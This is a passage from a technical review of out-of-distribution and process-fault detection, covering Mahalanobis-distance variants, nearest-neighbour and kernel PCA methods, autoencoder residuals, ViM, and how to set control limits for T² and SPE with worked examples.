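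Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this choice. If the features of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes share a covariance matrix, the class probabilities have the same form as those a standard classifier computes in its output layer. However, a classifier can have such an output layer without having normally distributed features.

One study compared two ways to detect OOD inputs: distance in the latent space and the highest class probability, which can be misleadingly high for OOD inputs. It trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of street numbers as OOD inputs. With thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the highest class probability detected 32% of the OOD images and the distance detected 55%.

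Two additions raised the detection rate to 96%. The first changes every pixel slightly to reduce the distance, then measures the distance again. The second combines distances from several layers of the network. But Lee and colleagues tuned these additions with 1,000 images from the same OOD collection. When they used deliberately altered normal images instead, the detection rate was 76%.

### Subtracting a background distance

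In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Ren, Fort and colleagues examined OOD inputs that resemble the training data. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it with CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs of other classes. Along the 120 components with the largest eigenvalues, the OOD images were clearly further from the class means than CIFAR-100 images. Along the remaining components, both were about equally far, and these components contributed so much to the sum that they hid the difference.

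Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance from the distance to each class:

R(x) = min over c of M_c(x) − M₀(x).

M_c is the distance to class c, and M₀ is computed from the mean and covariance of all the training features, regardless of class. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the variance within classes equals the overall variance, so the two distances cancel. In a direction that separates the classes, the overall variance is much larger, so M₀ is small and most of the class distance remains.

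The relative distance raised the AUROC from 75% to 81% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 53% to 69% for a benchmark of DNA sequences. It also helped with pretrained networks, raising the AUROC from 75% to 92% for requests to a virtual assistant that fell outside its known topics. After fine-tuning on the task, however, the ordinary distance reached 98% on these requests and the relative distance did no better. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help to tell classes apart, leaving little for the subtraction to correct.

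If an input is unusual only in a direction that does not separate the classes, the two distances cancel when subtracted, however far away the input is. The relative distance is therefore better suited to inputs near the data than to those far from it in an unexpected direction.

### Relative distance in language models

Models that write summaries or translations have no classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) represents a text by the average of the model's final-layer features over all its tokens (words or parts of words). It fits one normal distribution to the training texts and another to a broad collection of web text. The score is the text's distance from the first distribution minus its distance from the second, so a positive score means that the text is closer to general web text than to the training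 data.

They fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC news articles and then gave it other texts. For some CNN articles, its entire summary was "All images are copyrighted". The usual measure of a language model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own output, gave an AUROC of 42% on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which is worse than guessing. The table gives the AUROC of distances computed from the input text.

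| Task and OOD texts | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | 65% | 83% |
| Summaries: other news publishers | 80% | 93% |
| Summaries: Reddit stories | 97% | 99.8% |
| Translation: news from 2014 | 53% | 80% |
| Translation: Koran | 74% | 96% |
| Translation: legal texts | 51% | 39% |

The gain was largest for texts that the ordinary distance barely distinguished from normal ones. For the summarising model, distances computed from the output worked even better. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the ordinary distance reached 94% and the relative distance 96%.

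Legal texts were the exception, as the relative distance usually ranked them as more typical of the training data than the normal test texts. They shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test collection did, which may be why every method failed on them.

### Normalising the features

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows that a classifier's features often violate the assumption of a shared normal distribution. If the features of a class followed a normal distribution with many dimensions, their vectors would all have nearly the same length, but in several popular networks the lengths vary widely, both within and between classes. The measured distance then increases with the length of an input's feature vector, whether or not the input is OOD. Images of a single colour should be easy to detect, but they often produce short feature vectors and pass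 as in-distribution.

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length, both when estimating the means and covariance matrix and when testing a new input, so only the vector's direction counts. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 networks trained to classify ImageNet, with five collections of OOD images. The average FPR95, with normal images as the positive class, fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. For one network, SwinV2-B, it fell from 42% to 27%. Without normalisation, this network failed to detect 10 of 17 kinds of simple artificial image, but with it, the network detected them all.

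Normalisation worsened the results for three of the 44 networks by two to three percentage points. Two of the three were trained with a recipe that already produces vectors of fairly even length, so there was little to correct. An engineer can check for this before normalising by comparing the lengths of the reference features with those of simulated vectors drawn from the fitted distributions.

The relative distance performed less well in the same experiments. Without normalisation, subtracting the background lowered the average FPR95 only from 42.5% to 41.8%, and it raised FPR95 by 7 to 13 percentage points for three standard ResNets. With normalisation, the relative distance had an average FPR95 of 38.9%, which was worse than Mahalanobis++ alone.

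### When one ellipse fails

All the distances so far describe the data, or each class, as an ellipse, so they can fail to flag an input in a gap between clusters. In the earlier example of two operating modes, with means of −10 and +10 and each with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 0 has a T² of 0 from the pooled mean but 100 from the mean of either mode.

T² is also misleading if the data form a ring. The centre of the ring, where there are no data, has a T² of 0, and no labels divide the ring into natural groups. For such shapes, a detector can measure the distance to individual reference records instead.

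*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) normalises the features and uses the distance r from the input to its k-th nearest training example to estimate density. If a ball of radius r around the input contains k of the n training examples, the density there is roughly k/n divided by the ball's volume, so a large r means that data are sparse. In the two-cluster example, a reading of 0 would be several units from its nearest neighbour, while most normal readings would have neighbours within a small fraction of a unit.

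Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the features of each class and found that they did not follow a normal distribution. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 29% over five OOD collections, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five, but its average was higher because it did very badly on the other two. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average FPR95 was 55% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 87% for the Mahalanobis distance.

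Part of this advantage came from normalisation. On ImageNet, leaving it out raised the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour distance by 61 points. Those two comparisons used unnormalised features for the Mahalanobis distance. When Müller and Hein normalised them, the resulting method, Mahalanobis++, had an average FPR95 of 34.9% over their 44 networks, compared with 48.9% for the nearest-neighbour distance. Dropping the assumption of an ellipse therefore doesn't guarantee better detection, even when the assumption is false.

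Nearest-neighbour distances have practical drawbacks too. The detector has to store reference examples and search them for every input, although Sun and colleagues got nearly the same results on ImageNet with a random 1% of the training data. Euclidean distance also ignores correlations, so when the data form a narrow ellipse, it may miss a small deviation across the ellipse's width that T² would detect. If k is 1, a single faulty record in the reference data makes inputs near it look normal.

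The method works without a neural network on tables of ordinary measurements. *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (JMP, 2025) describes it as an alternative to Regularized T² in JMP, the program for which Ash and colleagues developed their own method. JMP standardises the variables and measures the distance to the nearest record.

### Kernel PCA

Kernel PCA fits a curved surface to the data by applying ordinary PCA to a transformed version of them. The analyst never has to compute the transformed data, because PCA needs only the inner products between records, and a kernel function supplies these directly. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

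k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls.

T² is unreliable in this setting. *Monitoring Statistics and Tuning of Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (Tan, Ottewill and Thornhill, 2020) explains that an input far from all the training data has a kernel value near 0 with every record. Its scores are then small, like those of an input at the centre of the data, so T² rises and then falls as an input moves away. The residual in the transformed space, measured by SPE, doesn't have this problem. In the paper's example, ordinary PCA needed both T² and SPE to detect three kinds of abnormal input, while the SPE of kernel PCA detected all three alone. Because the kernel is never below 0, this SPE levels off far from the data and can't distinguish a large deviation from a much larger one.

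The accepted region depends heavily on the kernel width σ. Tan and colleagues fitted kernel PCA to 500 points along a parabola. When σ was too small, the accepted region followed the noise in the training points, which would cause false alarms on new points. When σ was too large, kernel PCA behaved like ordinary PCA and the accepted region no longer followed the curve.

Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, chose a separate kernel width for each variable. They tested the method on simulated data from a chemical plant with 52 variables. Their charts detected two feed-temperature faults that conventional methods had missed in an earlier study. But they tuned the kernels with examples of faulty operation, so the result is weaker evidence that the method would detect faults nobody has recorded.

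*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that the residuals of ordinary PCA fail to separate normal from OOD features in neural networks. It proposes using either a cosine kernel, which amounts to normalising the features before PCA, or a combination of the cosine and Gaussian kernels. Computing kernel PCA exactly would be impractical, since a million training images require a matrix with a trillion entries. The version in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compares each input with only 2,000 to 5,000 selected reference points.

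### Novelty as added diversity

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) measures novelty by how much an input would add to the diversity of the training data. It measures diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains. The score is 1 if all the items are identical and equals the number of items if they have nothing in common. An input is novel if adding it to a class would raise that class's score.

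Computing this exactly for every input would be slow, so Pasarkar and Dieng approximate it using only the main direction of each class's normalised features. The larger the angle between that direction and the input's features, the more novel the input is. They then average the novelty over the most likely classes, giving more weight to those with higher predicted probabilities. For some datasets they also subtract the novelty relative to the whole training set, much as the relative Mahalanobis distance does.

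The table compares the method with the main alternatives on three datasets. The ImageNet figures are averages over three networks. The fourth row shows the normalised relative Mahalanobis distance with the same weighting by class probability.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| Kernel PCA | 92.3% | 80.5% | 69.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 91.4% | 81.6% | 86.8% |
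| Relative Mahalanobis++, weighted | 91.2% | 81.6% | 88.3% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 93.1% | 82.3% | 88.5% |

The methods differ little on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the Vendi Novelty Score leads the unweighted relative distance by 1.7 points, but weighting that distance by class probability closes nearly all of the gap. Most of the score's advantage may therefore come from the classifier's confidence rather than the new measure of diversity. The comparison omits the version of Mahalanobis++ without the background distance, which was the stronger version in Müller and Hein's tests.

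Speed is a clearer advantage. With ResNet-50, classifying an image and computing its Vendi Novelty Score took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 65 milliseconds for the relative Mahalanobis distance. The score also worked as well with 1% of the training data as with all of it. But it needs a classifier and three settings, which Pasarkar and Dieng chose using images of random noise. They warn that such images may not resemble the OOD inputs found in actual use.

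## Measuring the residual

The squared prediction error (SPE) measures how much of an input the latent space fails to reproduce. With PCA, an engineer computes it for a new input x in five steps:

1. Project the input onto the retained components to get its scores, t = Pᵀ(x − m). Here m is the reference mean, and each column of P is a retained component, written as a vector of length one.
2. Rebuild the input from its scores, x̂ = m + Pt.
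3. Subtract the rebuilt input from the original to get the residual, e = x − x̂.
4. Square each element of the residual.
5. Sum the squares, SPE = e₁² + e₂² + … + e_p², where p is the number of variables.

Suppose again that total cholesterol is exactly HDL plus LDL, so that the reference data lie on a plane. A new patient has average HDL, an LDL 30 units above average and a total 30 units below average. The nearest point on the plane has HDL 20 below average, LDL 10 above and the total 10 below, which is consistent because −20 + 10 = −10. The residuals are therefore 20, 20 and −20, and SPE is 1,200. HDL's residual is as large as the other two even though the patient's HDL is average, so a large residual doesn't prove that a variable's value is wrong.

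This patient and the consistent patient at the nearest point on the plane have the same scores on the retained components, so they have the same T² in those components and differ only in SPE. SPE equals the sum of the squared scores on the omitted components, whereas a full T² divides each squared score by its component's variance before summing.

### Input residual and output error

Despite its name, the squared prediction error is the error in reconstructing the model's input. Duma and colleagues write it as SPEx to make this clear. It does not directly measure the error in the predicted output, which is the difference between the true and predicted values and cannot be computed until the true value is measured.

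In a chemical plant, that measurement may come hours later. Nomikos and MacGregor (1995), in *Multi-way partial least squares in monitoring batch processes*, simulated a reactor that makes synthetic rubber in batches. Instruments record nine variables at 200 points during each batch, but the laboratory measures the rubber's quality only at the end. Nomikos and MacGregor fitted PLS to 50 good batches and computed SPE for new batches as the measurements arrived. In one test batch, a fault began about halfway through, and the SPE chart clearly showed it after the 105th measurement.

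The same model shows why a small SPE doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. It explained 91% of the variation in two of the five quality measures, but only 21% of the variation in particle size. Particle size depends mainly on the number of seed particles in the reactor at the start, which the nine variables hardly reflect. A batch with an unusual number of seed particles could therefore have a small SPE and a large error in its predicted particle size.

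The two components in this model also explained only 23% of the variation in the process measurements, so most of that variation remained in the residual.

### Standardising the residuals

Ordinary SPE gives every squared residual the same weight, although a model usually reproduces some variables much better than others. Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Standardized Q-statistic for improved sensitivity in the monitoring of residuals in MSPC*, illustrate the problem with data from the same simulated reactor. A residual of 0.02 adds 0.0004 to ordinary SPE whether it occurs in the reactor's temperature, where it is common, or in the density of the rubber mixture, where it is rare.

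Their standardised Q-statistic divides each residual by its standard deviation in the reference data before squaring it:

Q = (e₁/s₁)² + (e₂/s₂)² + … + (e_p/s_p)².

For batch data, each variable has a separate standard deviation at each point in time. The mixture's density then contributes heavily when its residual is large relative to its standard deviation at that time, and the reactor's temperature contributes less.

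Westerhuis and colleagues tested the standardised statistic on one normal batch and two batches with impurities in the feed. Ordinary SPE flagged only one of the contaminated batches. The other, which had a weaker contamination from the start, was well below the 95% limit. With the standardised statistic, both contaminated batches were above that limit and the normal batch was below it.

They also applied it to 47 batches from a DuPont polymerisation plant. One batch dropped from just above the 99% limit to just above the 95% limit, because its large residuals came at the start of the run, when large residuals were usual. Two others rose above the 95% limit. None of the 47 had a known fault, so the evidence for better detection comes mostly from a single simulated batch.

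Standardising can also bring back the difficulty that SPE was meant to avoid, because if the model reproduces a variable almost perfectly, its residual has a tiny standard deviation and a harmless deviation can dominate the sum. The statistic also ignores correlations among the residuals. Westerhuis and colleagues suggest scaling by the residuals' full covariance as a possible improvement, but that would require estimating many more numbers from the same batches.

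### When an autoencoder rebuilds too much

An autoencoder replaces the projection and rebuilding steps with two neural networks, an encoder E that produces the code and a decoder D that rebuilds the input from it. The residual is x − D(E(x)), and its squared length corresponds to SPE.

Training an autoencoder reduces its error on normal inputs but does not penalize rebuilding other inputs well. It therefore does not ensure that the autoencoder will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, though people often assume it will. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder only on handwritten zeros. It rebuilt some examples of other digits with less error than about half of the zeros in the test set.

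They suggest that such inputs lie near the surface of possible decoder outputs, but far from the part occupied by the training data. This is the nonlinear version of an input with a high T² and a low SPE. A larger code makes the problem worse, and if the code has as many numbers as the input, the network can learn to copy any input unchanged.

Denouden and colleagues therefore added the Mahalanobis distance between an input's code and the average training code to the reconstruction error. They first divided each term by its standard deviation on held-out normal images so that neither would dominate. For each of the ten digits, they trained autoencoders with ten code sizes on that digit alone and treated the other nine digits as OOD. The table gives the AUROC for autoencoders trained on the digit 2.

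| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error | Error plus distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 92% |
| 16 | 83% | 94% |
| 64 | 70% | 94% |
| 256 | 70% | 79% |
| 798 | 65% | 60% |

Adding the distance made the choice of code size matter much less, but the detector still performed poorly with the largest codes.

The gain was smaller when Denouden and colleagues used, for each digit, the code size that worked best for reconstruction error alone. The combination then raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits but lowered it from 92% to 80% for the digit 5. The average over all ten rose only from 92% to 93%. The images are also very simple, and each detector had a single digit as its normal class.

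### What to monitor in a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder turns each input into a probability distribution over codes, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that differ from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). An adversarial autoencoder also fits its codes to a standard normal distribution, using a second network trained to distinguish the codes from random draws from that distribution.

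Sergin and Yan (2019), in *High-dimensional Nonlinear Profile Monitoring based on Deep Probabilistic Autoencoders*, asked which statistics of these networks are worth monitoring. Their counterpart of SPE is the expected reconstruction error, averaged over the possible codes. Their counterpart of T² measures how far an input's code distribution is from the standard normal one:

½ × the sum over the code of (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

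This is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1, and it grows as they move away from those values.

Sergin and Yan simulated 64-by-64-pixel images of a gasket bead, a strip of sealing material. Apart from random noise, normal images differed in the bead's horizontal position and width. They trained each model on 256 normal images and set each limit at the 95th percentile of the values for another 256. They then introduced four kinds of fault. Two shifted the bead's position or width, which also vary among normal images. The other two added a constant to every pixel or multiplied every pixel by a constant. The table gives the share of faulty images detected at the largest shift, as a median over ten runs.

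| Fault | PCA: T² | PCA: SPE | Variational: code | Variational: residual | Adversarial: code | Adversarial: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant added | 5% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Pixels multiplied | 14% | 31% | 14% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Width shifted | 35% | 71% | 19% | 82% | 0% | 81% |
| Position shifted | 90% | 93% | 11% | 89% | 0% | 91% |

Limits set this way would also flag about 5% of normal images, so several of the code's results are no better than chance. The code missed changes in brightness, which is unsurprising because brightness didn't vary in the normal images. But it also missed shifts in position and width, which it should have represented.

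Sergin and Yan give two reasons. First, the networks encoded position and width in a roughly circular pattern around the code space, rather than as separate numbers in the code, so an image with an extreme position could have a code near the centre. Second, training pushes all codes towards the standard normal distribution, and the encoder kept doing this with images unlike any it had been trained on. The decoder then produced something close to a normal image, which left a large residual.

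This seems to conflict with Denouden and colleagues' finding that adding a distance in the code helps. One likely explanation is that their autoencoder was not trained to give its codes a normal distribution, so the codes of unfamiliar digits could lie far from the training codes. An engineer should therefore check that a network's code responds to known changes before relying on its T².

Sergin and Yan also tested the residual on photographs from a steel-rolling mill, with 338 normal images and 3,552 images of ten kinds of defect. On average across the ten kinds, the adversarial autoencoder detected 79% of the defective images, the variational autoencoder 75% and PCA 71%. PCA had an unfair advantage because Sergin and Yan chose its number of components using the test results. For one kind of defect, no model detected more than 22% of the images.

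The rebuilt images help explain the difference. Normal steel had a vertical pattern, and some defects had a horizontal one. PCA rebuilt these defects as blurry horizontal patterns, but the autoencoders replaced them with vertical patterns, and a defect is easier to detect when the model can't reproduce it.

When no examples of faults are available for choosing an autoencoder's settings, Sergin and Yan recommend the settings with the lowest reconstruction error on held-out normal images. In their simulations, a lower error almost always went with better detection, although the correlation was statistically significant in only about half the cases. They rely on the penalty on the codes to prevent the network from reconstructing every input well. Their advice is riskier for an ordinary autoencoder with a large code, which may reconstruct both normal and OOD inputs well.

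### The residual of a classifier's features

To monitor a classifier, an engineer can apply PCA to its features and compute their SPE. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) points out that an OOD image may have features far from those of normal images but still land among them after projection onto a few components. In that case, the difference appears in the residual.

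The classifier's own outputs can miss this evidence too. Its last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features. Any part of the features at right angles to all the class weights has no effect on these scores, however large it is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two sources of information by turning the residual into the score of an extra, "virtual" class. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) works as follows:

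1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the class scores no longer need a constant term.
2. Find the main components of the training features around this origin. Wang and colleagues keep 1,000 of them for networks with more than 1,500 features, and 512 for smaller ones.
3. Compute the length r of the input's residual, which is the square root of its SPE.
4. Multiply r by a constant α to get the virtual class score. To find α, divide the average of the highest class score on training images by the average residual length.
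5. Add the virtual score to the real ones and convert them all to probabilities in the usual way. The probability of the virtual class is the OOD measure.

With real class scores l₁ to l_C, that probability is

ViM = exp(αr) / (exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_C) + exp(αr)).

Suppose one class has a score of 10 and the others are negligible. If α is 2 and the residual length is 4, the virtual score is 8 and its probability is 12%. If the residual length is 6, the virtual score is 12 and its probability is 88%.

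ViM ranks inputs in the same order as αr − ln(exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_C)), which is the scaled residual minus the classifier's confidence. The logarithm is a common measure of that confidence and equals the energy score up to sign. ViM needs neither retraining nor examples of OOD images.

Wang and colleagues tested it on classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for BiT, a convolutional network (a standard design for images), on four OOD collections, including OpenImage-O (varied photographs), iNaturalist (plants and animals), and ImageNet-O (images selected because they fool detectors).

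| Method | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual alone | 81% | 98% | 77% | 82% | 84% |
| Energy score alone | 85% | 81% | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83% | 97% | 86% | 80% | 87% |
| ViM | 92% | 99% | 89% | 84% | 91% |

The residual performed very well on textures but poorly on iNaturalist, whose OOD images had the smallest average residual. The combined score, ViM, beat both of its components on every collection, but two methods based on the classifier's outputs did better on iNaturalist. ViM's advantage also nearly disappeared with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With that network, ViM averaged 96.2% and the Mahalanobis distance 96.0%.

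### Why the plain residual can fail

Later tests were less favourable to ViM. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used ResNet-50, another convolutional network, and a partly different set of OOD images. ViM's average AUROC was 85.8%, slightly below the 86.2% for the energy score alone. With MobileNet, a smaller network, ViM averaged 77% and the energy score 85%. ViM still did very well on textures with both networks. Wang and colleagues had criticised two of the four OOD collections, SUN and Places, because many of their images are hard to distinguish from ImageNet's own classes.

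Guan and colleagues also found that the PCA residual of ResNet-50's features was about as large for normal images as for OOD ones. To explain this, they wrote its length as

r = ‖h − m‖ × sin θ,

where h is the feature vector, m is the mean of the training features and θ is the angle between h − m and the retained subspace. The angle behaved as expected and was usually smaller for normal images. But normal images also had features further from the mean, and the two effects largely cancelled. For example, a normal image at a distance of 20 and an angle of 30 degrees has a residual of 10. An OOD image at a distance of 14 and an angle of 45 degrees has a residual of 9.9.

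To fix this, Guan and colleagues divide the residual by the length of the feature vector, which leaves mostly the angle. A similar normalisation made the Mahalanobis distance more reliable. The normalised residual still separated the images only weakly, so they multiply an existing confidence measure by one minus the normalised residual.

The best results came from combining the residual with ReAct, which cuts off unusually large feature values before computing the energy score. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, adding the residual raised ReAct's average AUROC from 93% to 96% and lowered its FPR95, with normal images as the positive class, from 31% to 19%. Most other combinations also improved. On CIFAR-10, however, adding the residual to ReAct slightly raised one network's FPR95, from 25.9% to 27.5%, even though its AUROC improved.

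The best detection method seems to depend on the kind of network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares many detectors on four datasets of small images. Methods based on residuals and reconstruction did best on fine-tuned vision transformers. On convolutional networks, measures based on the gap between class scores did best for OOD images close to the training data. The paper links these differences to how tightly each class's features cluster. Methods that describe the overall shape of the data did better when the clusters were looser.

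### Training the subspace with outliers

Recent methods apply PCA to different quantities or choose the subspace differently. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) average the network's gradients within each class, then apply PCA to the averages. The gradients describe how the network's output would change if its weights changed. The paper reports more consistent results across image benchmarks than existing methods.

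Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a classifier on both normal images and outliers. Their method, RecOE, learns one subspace for the features of normal images and another for those of outliers. Training reduces each group's residual in its own subspace and penalises small residuals in the other. The detector subtracts an input's SPE in the normal subspace from its SPE in the outlier subspace, and a low result indicates an OOD input.

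On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the average FPR95 was 84% for the ordinary PCA residual, 50% for Mahalanobis++ and 36% for RecOE. Much of RecOE's improvement over Mahalanobis++ required retraining the network. When Shen and colleagues froze the network and learned only the subspaces, FPR95 was 47%. Comparing two residuals contributed less to the improvement, since a version that learned and used only the normal subspace had an FPR95 of 38%.

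RecOE helped most with OOD images similar to the normal ones, where its FPR95 was 41%, against 71% for Mahalanobis++. For more distant OOD images, Mahalanobis++ was slightly better. RecOE had the advantage of using outliers from a much larger version of ImageNet, which the other two methods didn't use. In a harder test, Shen and colleagues treated 100 ImageNet classes as normal and 800 others as outliers. RecOE had a better FPR95 than standard training with outliers, but a worse AUROC, at 81% against 86%.

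### Reading T² and SPE together

T² and SPE can each be low or high relative to their own limits, which gives four cases. A sample can be abnormal even when both are low. For example, with ordinary PCA, one of the feed-temperature faults in Duma and colleagues' simulated plant hardly affected either statistic, whatever the number of components.

A single problem can raise both statistics. If LDL is recorded far too high and the other readings are correct, the error moves the patient both along the plane and away from it. A familiar pattern can also raise both if the true relation is curved, because the data then leave the plane as they move away from the centre.

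| T² | SPE | What it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The input resembles the reference data, or the measurements don't reflect what has changed | A patient with ordinary, consistent cholesterol readings |
| High | Low | A familiar pattern has gone further than usual | A patient with very high cholesterol of every kind |
| Low | High | A relation among the variables has broken, although the scores are ordinary | Spectra of the same tablets from a second instrument |
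| High | High | The input is extreme and also breaks the usual relations, perhaps because of one large error | A typing error that multiplies LDL by ten |

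## Setting a limit for one statistic

T² and SPE have no natural cut-off between normal inputs and extrapolation. An engineer therefore picks a false alarm rate, such as 1%, and sets the control limit so that this share of new normal inputs will exceed it. To do this, the engineer needs the statistic's distribution among normal inputs, which they can either derive from an assumption about the data or estimate from normal records.

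The methods are applied to the same example so that their limits can be compared. An engineer has 100 normal records of five standardised variables. PCA gives eigenvalues of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The engineer keeps the first two components, which account for 80% of the variance. T² covers these two components and SPE covers the other three. The target is a 1% false alarm rate for each statistic on its own. Using both together raises the overall rate, so they need a joint limit.

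### Three formulas for T²

If normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean and covariance are known exactly, T² is a sum of squared independent standard Gaussian variables, one for each retained component. It therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with that many degrees of freedom. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) gives a percentile of this distribution as a limit for T². With two components, the 99th percentile is 9.21.

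In practice the engineer has only estimates of the mean and covariance, and the errors in them tend to make T² larger for new inputs. A limit that uses the F distribution allows for this. For n reference records and a retained components, Arnese-Feffin, Facco and colleagues (2024), in *Systematizing product design by latent-variable modeling*, write it as

T² limit = F × a(n − 1)(n + 1) / (n(n − a)).

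Here F is the 99th percentile of the F distribution with a and n − a degrees of freedom. In the example, F is 4.829 and the factor after it is 2.041, so the limit is 9.85. *Nonlinear process fault detection and identification using kernel PCA* (Samuel and Cao, 2016) leaves out the factor (n + 1)/n, which accounts for the error in the estimated mean. Without that factor, the limit is 9.76.

Records that went into the estimates need a lower limit, since their distances come out smaller. Their T² follows a rescaled beta distribution, which gives

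T² limit = B × (n − 1)²/n,

where B is the 99th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters a/2 and (n − a − 1)/2. The example gives 0.0906 × 98.01, or 8.88. According to SAS's *The SHEWHART Procedure*, Gnanadesikan and Kettenring showed in 1972 that this distribution is exact, and Tracy, Young and Mason used it in 1992 to set the first limits for a chemical process that was starting up. The proof concerns the original variables. SAS's *Details* and *Statistical Process Monitoring of Isolated and Persistent Defects in Complex Geometrical Shapes* (2023) apply the same formula to principal component scores. There it is an approximation, as is the F limit, because both formulas treat the components as if the engineer had fixed them in advance.

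JMP's *Statistical Details for Individual Observations* (2021) uses the beta limit in Phase I, when the engineer checks the fitting records, and the F limit in Phase II, when new inputs arrive. The table shows the results of applying each limit to new inputs, with 100 reference records and with 20.

| Formula | Limit, 100 records | False alarms on new inputs | Limit, 20 records | False alarms on new inputs |
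|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9.85 | 1.0% | 13.3 | 1.0% |
| Chi-squared | 9.21 | 1.3% | 9.21 | 3.3% |
| Beta | 8.88 | 1.5% | 7.55 | 5.6% |

The choice of limit makes little difference with 100 records and two components, but it matters a great deal when records are few or components are many. In the earlier case of 30 records and ten variables, the wrong limit flagged about 45% of normal inputs. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), a case study at Ford, uses the beta limit for kernel PCA scores from transmission tests. That limit is appropriate for the transmissions used to estimate the mean and covariance, but new transmissions require the F limit.

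All three formulas assume normally distributed data, and this assumption is most likely to fail in the far tail. If a single score instead follows a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same variance, the 99% chi-squared limit would flag about 2.1% of in-distribution inputs rather than the intended 1%, even with a perfect estimate of the variance.

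### Two formulas for SPE

If the scores on the omitted components are normally distributed, SPE is a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables, with the omitted eigenvalues as weights. No simple formula gives the percentiles of such a sum, so engineers approximate them.

Jackson and Mudholkar's approximation, which SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* traces to work by Jensen and Solomon in 1972, raises SPE to a power that makes its skewed distribution nearly bell-shaped. It then takes a percentile of the bell curve and reverses the power. The calculation needs three sums over the omitted eigenvalues:

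- θ₁ = 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1
- θ₂ = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38
- θ₃ = 0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³ = 0.16

The power is

h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²) = 0.261,

and the limit is

SPE limit = θ₁ × [1 + z h₀√(2θ₂)/θ₁ + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h₀).

For a 1% false alarm rate, z is 2.326, the 99th percentile of the standard normal distribution. The term in brackets is 1 + 0.530 − 0.073 = 1.457. Raising this to the power 1/0.261 gives a limit of 4.22.

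The other approximation replaces the weighted sum with a single chi-squared variable, multiplied by a constant g and with h degrees of freedom. The idea goes back to the statistician George Box, and Nomikos and MacGregor brought it into batch monitoring. Such a variable has mean gh and variance 2g²h. Setting these equal to the mean m and variance s² of SPE on normal records gives

g = s²/(2m) and h = 2m²/s².

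The formula for h is the same as the one for N in the degrees-of-freedom plot. In the example, the eigenvalues give a mean of θ₁ = 1 and a variance of 2θ₂ = 0.76, so g is 0.38 and h is 2.63. The 99th percentile of chi-squared with 2.63 degrees of freedom is about 10.6, which makes the limit 4.02.

For these eigenvalues, the exact 99th percentile, calculated numerically, is 4.10, which is between the two approximations. The Jackson–Mudholkar limit would flag about 0.9% of normal inputs and the scaled chi-squared limit about 1.1%, both close enough to the intended 1%.

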